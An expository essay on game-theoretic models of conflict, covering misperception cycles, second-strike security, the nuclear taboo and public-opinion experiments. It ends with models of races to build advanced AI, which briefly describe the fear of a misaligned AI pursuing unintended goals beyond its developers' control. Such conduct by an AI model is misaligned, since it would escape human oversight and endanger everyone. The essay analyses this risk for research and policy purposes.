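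If both sides can see when one of them has misread a move, they are certain to settle into peace eventually. A side that knows its peaceful move looked hostile understands why its rival has turned hostile, so it does not think worse of the rival and can keep trying for peace.

If misperceptions are private, a single mistake can trap the two sides in conflict forever. Suppose the second side mistakes the first side's peaceful opening move for a hostile one. It then thinks the first side is 92% likely to be bad, so it is hostile when its turn comes to move first. The first side, unaware of the mistake, sees an apparently hostile move, raises its estimate that the second side is bad from 10% to 85%, and is hostile in return. From then on, both sides are hostile in every round, and neither learns anything more, because a normal type and a bad type would behave the same way. If 1% of peaceful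 moves look hostile, two peaceful states have at least a 1% chance of ending up in this trap.

The third possibility is that memories are short. In a model from *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), each generation knows what the other side seemed to do last, but not how the conflict began. As time passes, it becomes more likely that an accident has set off a conflict, so each side can infer less from the conflict about what the other is like. Eventually one side decides that the conflict may well have started by mistake and tries a peaceful move. Peace then lasts until the next misperception. The table shows the results with the same payoffs and the same 10% suspicion.

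| Chance that a peaceful move looks hostile | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 2.9% |
| 0.01% | 572 | 2.8% |

Making misperceptions a hundred times rarer barely reduces the amount of conflict. When mistakes are rare, a hostile-looking move is stronger evidence that the other side is bad, so states wait much longer before trying peace again. Reducing mistrust works better, since lowering the initial suspicion from 10% to 5% would cut the share of rounds with conflict by about half. This contradicts a well-known result by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose one-shot model implies that tragic conflicts between peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially when information is good.

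Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the cycles with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 to 1902, lived in relative peace for four decades, and went back to war in the 1940s. The pattern fits, but the parties also had real differences, and wars can stop and start for many reasons. The empirical studies of mistrust that Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite mostly concern ethnic and civil conflict rather than nuclear rivals.

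The cycles also require both sides to survive their conflicts. If every round of conflict carried a small fixed risk of nuclear war, making misperceptions rarer would hardly lower the long-run hazard, because the two sides would spend about as much time in conflict as before. But if the first hostile response were always fatal, there would be no long conflicts, and making misperceptions a hundred times rarer would make the hazard a hundred times smaller.

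### How secure a second strike has to be

The main objection to this view is that nuclear states with a secure second-strike force gain nothing by attacking first. Jervis himself makes this point, and adds that each side can have such a force without threatening the other's.

The usual reply is that no second strike is perfectly secure. Jervis mentions that it could be weakened by missiles with several separately aimed warheads and by better methods of finding submarines. Suppose each side has 200 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. About 20 of the victim's missiles survive a first strike if each of the attacker's missiles carries one warhead, but only about 2 survive if each carries two.

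Disarmament can have a similar effect. Schelling warned that the risk of surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles. If each side cuts its force from 200 single-warhead missiles to 50, the number that would survive a first strike falls from 20 to 5, which may be too few to deter an attack.

Missile defences can also weaken a second strike. When President George W. Bush began to deploy a new system in 2002, the United States argued that it would only reduce the damage from an incoming attack. Russia and China called it destabilising. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, find some support for this objection. A shield makes a state less afraid of a surprise attack, but it also protects the state from retaliation if it attacks first. The reduced fear of surprise attack matters only at the start of a war, while the protection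 from retaliation continues throughout.

A shield that does not weaken the attacker's first strike can still make peace easier to keep, but with a discount factor of 0.95, it must help the victim of a surprise attack more than 20 times as much as it helps a side in each round of ordinary war. An alliance that promises help only to members that did not attack first avoids this problem, as long as the allies can tell who started the war.

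But a second strike doesn't have to be perfect to keep the peace. Suppose that peace is worth 0 and suffering nuclear retaliation is worth -100. A first strike has some chance of disarming a rival that waits, in which case the attacker escapes unharmed. If both sides strike at once, each has half that chance of escaping. A side that waits and is attacked always gets -100. The table shows how sure a government must be that an attack is coming before it does better by striking first.

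| Chance that a first strike disarms the rival | Certainty of attack needed to justify striking first |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |

In a global game with these payoffs, peace breaks down only if a first strike has more than a two-thirds chance of success. Two states with large submarine forces are therefore unlikely to go to war out of mutual suspicion alone. A false alarm is more dangerous, because it could make a government almost certain that an attack was under way. If a first strike had even a 10% chance of disarming the other side, a government more than 95% sure it was under attack would have a reason to launch. With a perfectly secure second strike, it would lose nothing by waiting to find out whether the alarm was real.

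## The view that restraint is a convention

The strike game has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, and a government's best choice depends on which one it expects. Some scholars think governments refrain from using nuclear weapons largely because everyone expects restraint, and that every year without nuclear use strengthens this expectation. On this view, restraint is a convention, a pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it, like driving on the right.

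Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), traces how American leaders came to think this way. In 1953 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons and wanted to "remove the taboo" on their use. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy that treated them "as available for use as other munitions". By 1964 President Johnson was saying that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years". The number particularly impressed Schelling because it implied that the years of restraint were an investment, which a single use would destroy.

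The best evidence for a convention comes from wars in which fear of nuclear retaliation was weak. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, even though it lost there. Schelling thought the prospect of retaliation gave the superpowers a different reason not to use them on each other, so these cases are weaker evidence about a war between two nuclear states. The convention also cannot explain how non-use began. Schelling did not recall anyone worrying much during the Korean War about spoiling a future tradition of non-use.

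### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling had already explained why the convention ruled out any use. He called a solution a focal point if people who cannot communicate tend to choose it because each expects the others to. For example, two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place might both go to Grand Central Station.

Enemies who want to limit a war have a similar problem, since they mostly have to settle on the limits without talking. Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them or anything else. He predicted that only people who chose a simple limit would match many others. Nuclear weapons come in so many sizes and have so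 many uses that any line between acceptable and unacceptable uses looks arbitrary, with the obvious exception of a ban on all use.

The same reasoning applies to poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had but did not use. According to a passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous", while "some gas" leaves both sides to work out how much, where and against whom.

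This view explains some attitudes that otherwise look odd. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off small thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling recalled in his lecture that American arms controllers and energy analysts all dismissed the idea without giving reasons. If the line lies between nuclear explosions and everything else, even a useful explosion can blur it. Decades earlier, Schelling had also noted that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could start by using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth.

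A convention can also hold while one side denies that it exists. Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union officially maintained that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war.

### Taboo or tradition

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives morality a larger role. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she argued that one cannot explain the American record of non-use without a norm against nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she describes a widespread revulsion toward all nuclear weapons, large or small, that has made battlefield uses some American officials once considered plausible "practically unthinkable".

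T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers "tradition" to "taboo". Governments have considered using nuclear weapons and still plan for it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict taboo. He argues that they have held back because of the weapons' terrible effects and the damage that breaking with precedent would do to their reputation.

Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, doubt that the two ideas are incompatible, and in practice they probably overlap. But they work differently in a game. A taboo changes the payoffs, because using the weapon becomes a loss in itself. Suppose each government in the strike game feels an extra loss of t whenever it strikes. Refraining is then better as long as the chance of being attacked is below (2 + t)/3, compared with 2/3 without a taboo. If t is more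 than 1, refraining is better even for a government that is certain it will be attacked, so the violent equilibrium disappears.

A tradition of restraint works by keeping the expected chance of attack low, without changing the payoffs. This makes it more vulnerable to another state's violation than restraint based on abhorrence. If another state used a nuclear weapon, a government that had refrained because everyone else did would have to reconsider, while one that finds the weapons abhorrent would have as much reason to refrain as before, and perhaps more.

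### A signal that tells one side to yield

Conventions can also solve chicken, where the two sides need to do different things. Aumann showed how in 1974 with the concept of correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a signal before choosing. The rule for sending signals is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following its own signal when the others follow theirs.

The simplest signal is a coin toss that both sides can see. On heads, the first side yields and the second stands firm, and on tails they do the reverse. Neither side gains by disobeying, because each result leads to one of chicken's two pure equilibria. With the payoffs used here, each side averages 2 a round and they never crash. In the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game, each averages 1.5 and they crash a quarter of the time.

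Private signals can do better than a coin toss. In a well-known version of chicken, each side gets 6 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. A coin toss to decide who yields gives each side 4.5 on average. If instead a mediator picks one of the three safe outcomes with equal probability and tells each side only its own part, a side told to yield knows that its rival is equally likely to yield or stand firm. It expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from standing firm, so it yields. Each side now averages 5, and they still avoid a crash.

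The coin also works in chicken with death, and unlike the trigger strategy, it works even if neither government cares about the future. But it handles mistakes as badly as a permanent punishment does. In every round, one side stands firm on purpose, so if the other misreads the coin 1% of the time, they crash about once in 100 rounds.

Possession can determine which side yields in a crisis, just as a coin toss could, though no government would let a coin decide. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied animals that follow the rule "stand firm if you were here first, otherwise yield", which he called the bourgeois strategy. Suppose each animal is the owner in half its contests and the payoffs are those in the chicken table.

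| Strategy in a population that respects ownership | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect ownership | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Always stand firm | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always yield | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Once the rule that intruders give way to owners is common, an animal that ignores it does worse, so the rule persists. The opposite rule would be just as stable. Both sides only have to be able to see which animal is the owner, and ownership does not have to make that animal stronger or the prize more valuable to it.

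The biologist Nick Davies reported in 1978 that speckled wood butterflies settled contests over patches of sunlight in this way, with the resident always winning. When he tricked two butterflies into each acting as the resident, they fought for about ten times as long. (Later researchers suggested that residents may win partly because the sun has warmed them up.) States could face the same problem when they disagree about the status quo. In October 1962, Kennedy could see himself as defending a Cuba without Soviet missiles, while Khrushchev could regard missiles that had already arrived as his to keep.

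Borders have served as signals even during a war. In the Korean War, American forces did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Schelling says that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria would touch their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip on the way to their targets, and so keep to the rule.

### Which convention lasts

Restraint and attack may both be conventions. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published a way to predict which of two conventions will be more common. In their models, players usually choose the best response to what others have done recently, but occasionally make a mistake. Over a very long time, enough mistakes will coincide to tip the population from one convention to the other, and later back again. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly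 all its time at the convention that takes more mistakes to leave, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

In this example, ten governments play the strike game with each other. Each responds to the share of the ten that struck in the previous round, and each does the opposite of what it intended 1% of the time. With the original payoffs, refraining is better unless more than two thirds of the others are likely to strike. Peace therefore breaks down only if seven governments strike by mistake in the same round, while mutual attack ends as soon as four refrain by mistake. In the second row of the table, the loss from striking a peaceful rival is 0.5 instead of 2.

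| Loss from striking a peaceful rival | Mistakes that end peace | Average wait | Mistakes that end mutual attack | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 860 billion rounds | 4 | 500,000 rounds |
| 0.5 | 4 | 500,000 rounds | 7 | 860 billion rounds |

The ten governments are at peace in all but about one round in 1.7 million in the first row, and almost always at war in the second. The switch happens when the loss is 1, which is also where peace breaks down in a global game. The two thresholds match because both theories select the risk-dominant equilibrium in a two-by-two coordination game.

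This is encouraging for the original strike game, but the theory assumes that players can return from either convention. If mutual attack kills everyone, the population can't recover by making four mistakes. In the very long run everyone is dead in both rows, so stochastic stability can no longer distinguish between them. All that still matters is how long peace lasts, and it lasts longer in the first row.

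Even that wait is far too long an estimate for nuclear war, because the calculation assumes that six governments can strike by mistake in one round and then return to peace. With ten governments and a 1% mistake rate, at least one strikes by mistake in about one round in ten. If a single strike were fatal, catastrophe would come after about ten rounds on average, even if every government firmly believed in the convention. These numbers are invented, but any convention can withstand mistakes only if the players survive them.

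The theory is therefore most useful for smaller violations, such as the use of one nuclear weapon on a battlefield. Schelling asked in his lecture whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. He thought renewed horror might have strengthened it, or the weapons might have proved effective and become ordinary, and he concluded that nobody knows which would have happened.

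The answer depends on how people form their expectations. If they go by frequency, as in the models of Kandori, Young and their colleagues, one use in eighty years should hardly change what anyone expects. If they rely on focal points, a single use could change a great deal, because "none" would no longer describe what states do and no other limit stands out. Schelling took the more pessimistic view in *The Strategy of Conflict*, warning that the main inhibition might vanish with the first use. He therefore thought that a government using nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, should care more about the precedent than about the island.

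If each year of restraint strengthens the convention, the yearly hazard falls, perhaps fast enough for the hazards to have a finite sum. The theory does not guarantee this. In the model with ten governments, the convention is no stronger after a million peaceful rounds than after one, because the governments remember only the last round.

### When peace makes governments bolder

A long peace could also make war more likely. The strategist Herman Kahn warned early in the Cold War that governments would become less willing to compromise as peace continued, because war would seem less and less real to them.

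Kahn's warning makes good sense in chicken. Suppose a government judges its rival only by the rival's record. A standard estimate of the chance of something that has not happened in n attempts is 1/(n + 2). After ten crises in which the rival has always yielded, the government would put the chance that the rival stands firm next time at 1/12, or about 8%. In chicken with death at a discount factor of 0.95, standing firm is a good gamble if this chance is below 2.5%, provided the rival will not punish it later. The government reaches that point after about 40 peaceful crises. If the rival has been counting in the same way, both stand firm in the same crisis and crash.

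The strike game is an anti-coordination game, so the same record of restraint tempts a government to attack instead of building trust as it would in a coordination game. After 40 rounds without an attack, a government would put the chance of one at about 2.4%, and it should strike first whenever that chance is below two thirds.

Schelling and Kahn could therefore both be right. Eighty years without nuclear use may have made a surprise attack less likely but leaders more willing to push a rival in a crisis, because they find it hard to believe that the crisis could turn nuclear. The evidence from Cuba is mixed, as the frightened leaders Nye describes and the Soviet build-up show, and one crisis cannot settle how a long peace affects governments that have never been through such a crisis.

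### Would the public object?

If there is a taboo, ordinary people should reject nuclear use even when it has military advantages. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reported the first large experiment to test this. Americans read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

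Respondents who opposed nuclear use mostly feared that it would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is hard to reconcile with a strict taboo, but it fits a tradition quite well.

In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a ground invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% if it would kill 2 million. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later reran the experiment with questions about ethics and the laws of war, and found that norms against attacking civilians reduced support for the strike.

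Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino used the method in Britain, France, Israel and the United States in 2022. In the scenario, as Battistelli and Farruggia describe it, terrorists in Libya are preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital that would kill an estimated 3,000 people. A nuclear strike has a 90% chance of stopping them and a conventional strike 45%, with 2,700 deaths either way. French respondents were about as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were at least as willing.

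Critics object that the story pushes respondents toward the nuclear option, because its headline reports the military chiefs' view that a nuclear strike doubles the chance of success. Ordinary polls find much more opposition. When Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians in January 2025, 81% said that nuclear weapons were fundamentally different and that using them was always wrong, while 10% thought it appropriate in some cases. The researchers think that ordinary polls measure detached opinion, while the story measures an emotional reaction to a threat. The public's response in a crisis would presumably be closer to the emotional reaction. However, the Italian question left out any military benefit, so the two results do not really conflict.

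Some evidence suggests that people are averse to the weapon itself. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin varied the civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon independently. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that Americans favoured strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were somewhat less effective, and that the type of weapon still mattered when deaths and effectiveness were the same. The aversion seems real but open to trade-offs, like a moderate value of t in the strike game.

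In most of these scenarios, the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same is true of experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, where 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. Such scenarios are a fair test of the convention Schelling saw in Korea and Afghanistan, but a poor guide to a crisis between two nuclear powers.

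An experiment in Russia tested scenarios closer to such a crisis. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) reports a June 2024 survey that asked 1,600 people about nuclear strikes that would save the Russian army from defeat. Only 29% supported a limited strike on a NATO base in Poland, almost the same as the 28% in the researchers' 2021 study, despite three years of nuclear threats from Moscow. Support was about as low for a strike on a military target in Ukraine to avoid losing Crimea. Support for a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea was 36%.

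Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* attributes the small change in Russian support for nuclear use since 2021 to two larger changes that offset each other: talk of nuclear use has made the idea seem more normal to Russians, while their fear of NATO's retaliation has grown. If this is right, support could rise quickly once that fear faded.

Attitudes elsewhere have changed. *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A newer project, *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), repeats pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 participants, including paired studies in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The abstract for its June 2026 presentation gave no results.

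Experts also disagree about whether the taboo is weakening. Tannenwald titled her contribution to *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* (Tannenwald, Acton and Vaynman) "The Great Unraveling", while Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, still counts the taboo among the main parts of the nuclear order that remain intact.

Leaders make the decision, and they may know and fear things that survey respondents do not. But they seem to pay attention to what the public wants. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and British and American government employees. Public support made participants significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none.

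## Technologies that are dangerous to build

A state can own nuclear weapons for decades without harming anyone, because they cause disaster only if someone uses them. Other technologies may cause disaster just by being built. Scientists working on the first atomic bomb feared for a time that setting it off would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated that the chance was small and went ahead. If the chance had been large, a country could have destroyed itself and its enemies without attacking anyone.

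Recent models of this situation use advanced AI as their example, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work that people do, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The fear is that such a system would be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and that they would lose control of it. Hunter Ash, a critic of this fear, wrote in 2026 that for those who hold it, making AGI and "firing" it "are the same action", and concluded that deterrence cannot work. A state that refrains from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds, unlike a nuclear state that holds its fire.

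A nuclear rivalry with a constant hazard is certain to end in catastrophe eventually, but a race to build a dangerous technology can also end well. Suppose the first system anyone builds has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise removes the danger permanently because its owner can control whatever others build later. The total chance of catastrophe then never exceeds 20%, however long the rivalry lasts. That chance depends on whether anyone builds the system and how dangerous it still is when they do.

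### A race that someone always wins

The later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to that team and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

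Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is

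1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. The table compares this with two other cases, for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own system. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

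Knowing rivals' progress also tends to increase the danger, since a leader who sees that a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. Reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.2 cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to about 10%.

Some team always builds the AI in this model, so it cannot show whether rivals might all refrain.

### When not building is an equilibrium

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, answers Ash with a model in which they can. Two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence or pause. Winning the race with an aligned system is worth W, losing to one is worth −W, and doom is worth −D to both. The system that wins the race causes doom with probability q. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out.

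| Payoff to the row player | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1−q)W − qD |
| Build | (1−q)W − qD | −qD |

Against a side that builds, building is always better, by (1−q)W. Against a side that pauses, building is better only if (1−q)W is larger than qD, which means that

q < W/(W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below this threshold and a stag hunt when it is above. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is ninety-nine times as bad. It is as high as 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good, though Ash thought deterrence would need a chance of doom "well north of 50%".

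Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. The post concludes that, by such leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be feasible. But feasible cooperation may not happen, because a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both sides build. Pausing is better only if the chance that the other side builds is below 1 − (1−q)W/(qD), where q is the chance of doom, W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm from doom. The table assumes that D is nine times W.

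| Chance of doom | Pausing is better if the chance that the other side builds is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never better |
| 10% | 0% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |

At a 10% chance of doom, even slight mistrust is enough to restart the race. To hold under strategic risk, a pause would have to be risk-dominant, which requires a chance of doom above 2W/(2W + D), or about 18% in this example.

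Having more rivals makes it harder to trust that none will build, but it doesn't change the original threshold. At a 20% chance of doom, a side should still pause if it faces five rivals who are each 10% likely to build, but it should build if it faces ten.

The post makes four main assumptions: losing is as bad as winning is good, both sides are equally likely to win, only the winner's system matters, and nothing happens if neither side builds. The first two do not affect the threshold, because it depends only on what a side gains by building alone. The post is therefore right that the fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does make a pause more fragile. If losing and doom were both nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing would be risk-dominant only above a 40% chance of doom.

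The fourth assumption is harder to judge. A commenter objected that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way would put a much higher value on W. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

Dropping the third assumption changes the game most. Suppose that when both sides build and the winner's system is safe, the loser's system still causes doom with probability r. Joining the race then changes a side's payoff by (1−q)(W − rD), which is negative if r is above W/D. Each side then does best to pause even if the other builds, so neither needs to trust the other. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and both systems are equally dangerous, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is below 10%.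 It is a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%. Above that, pausing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They argued that the usual reasons for racing also make the race extremely dangerous. Those reasons are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive.

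Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar threshold for two countries choosing whether to develop AGI carefully or fast. If either country chooses speed, both lose c. If speed raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is less than a fifth of the advantage of coming first, and a coordination game when c is larger.

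### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that rational rivals will deploy AGI however bad the catastrophe would be. In the simplest version, the first to deploy pays a cost I and takes the whole prize W if the system is aligned, while the follower gets nothing. If the system is misaligned, both lose D.

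| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | (1−q)W − qD − I |
| Follow | −qD |

The term qD appears in both rows, so it cancels when a side compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever (1−q)W exceeds I, no matter how large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if (1−q)W exceeds I + qD. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region", because there each side deploys to beat its rival even though it expects a net loss.

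Suppose the chance of doom is 10%, deploying costs 1 and doom causes a loss of 100. Rivals then race once the prize is worth more than 1.1, but deploying is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 12.2. If doom causes a loss of 1,000 instead, rivals still race above 1.1, but deploying is worthwhile only above about 112. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region, where rivals race even though deploying isn't worthwhile, without delaying the race.

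Tan explains this with real options theory, which treats the chance to invest as an option that a firm can use now or keep for later. If an investment is irreversible and its result uncertain, waiting has value because the firm may learn that the investment would be a mistake. In an ordinary technology race, a firm that waits also loses no money if its rival's product fails. But a misaligned AGI built by a rival would kill those who waited too, so waiting gives up the prize without protecting them from the rival's mistake.

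The model does not fully support this explanation. Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves it to later research to value the option to wait. The model assumes that misalignment becomes less likely with more time for safety research, so both sides would be safer if both waited. The comparison between leading and following omits the possibility that both wait.

If deploying costs nothing, it is worthwhile in Tan's model when q < W/(W + D), the same threshold as in the LessWrong post. The suicide region therefore starts where the prisoner's dilemma ends and the stag hunt begins. The two models differ in what each side expects its rival to do. The post compares building alone with nobody building, while Tan compares it with the rival building. Tan makes this explicit when discussing Abraham and colleagues, whose model describes the time before a race. In a race already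 under way, Tan writes, "the opponent's acceleration is the default".

Under that assumption, racing is the best response in both models. But Tan's payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which nobody deploys. A side that was sure its rival would never deploy would get 0 by waiting and a negative payoff by deploying anywhere in the suicide region. The racing equilibrium Tan found is the bad one in a stag hunt. Whether the rivals are stuck in it depends on whether each can still convince the other that it would stop.

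The same assumption explains much of Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. In Tan's nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the cost of war counts only against striking, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. This assumes that the rival also waits. In the strike game, a government that is sure of being attacked gets −4 by striking and −5 by waiting, so most of the cost of war cancels out there too. The two cases differ because the threat of a second strike gives the rival a reason to wait, while a side that has not built AGI cannot threaten to punish one that has built it successfully.

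The two accounts also differ on the effect of a warning shot, a limited AI disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is. If it raises the estimated chance of doom from 5% to 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game in the LessWrong model changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in which pausing is risk-dominant. In Tan's model, the same increase in risk raises the prize at which rivals start to race only from 1.05 to 1.25 times the cost of deploying.

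A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because a developer that believes this will deploy sooner the more it fears doom. The loss from doom, D, then no longer cancels out, and the value of going first rises by D times the difference in the chance of doom. If D is 100 and a developer thinks its system is two percentage points safer, the value of going first rises by 2, which is twice the cost of deploying in the example above.

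Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. This acceleration fits the model, but it would also fit a prisoner's dilemma between leaders who thought the experts were exaggerating.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and suggests changing the payoffs instead. One proposal is to make developers pay a deposit that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. Closing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of 2D, which Tan accepts nobody could pay if D is the cost of global ruin. Another proposal is to share the prize with the follower, who would need to receive about 48% of it if the chance of doom were 10%, the cost were 1 and the loss from doom were 100.

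### How the number of racers changes the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantified a race between AI companies in November 2026. The race covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. More of this research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

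| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common plan, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
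| Common plan | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second and last rows differ because the decision-makers count different gains and risks. Under a common plan, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the sum of the hazards by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab racing against two others counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so discounting alone raises the reduction it requires to 0.75 points. The chance to take the prize from its rivals adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. The total rises from 5.0 with two labs to 10.6 with four, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the hazard.

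The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal that offered both figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the size of the advantage from finishing early so that three labs would spend that much. The other rows follow from these choices and some further assumptions.

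The 6% depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Gan fitted this rate to another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a 40% risk under strict regulation. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and the labs would not slow down even under a common plan. The common plan also relies on computing power doubling every six months. This amounts to about 2,900-fold growth in 69 months, which lets labs finish while spending almost none of their computing power on capability research.

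Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs, which the common plan lowered to 3.8%. If the chance is below about 12%, three labs won't choose the assumed pace, however large the advantage from finishing early. The figure for four or five labs has a separate weakness. These labs spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, leaving none for customers, which is possible only because the model ignores revenue from customers.

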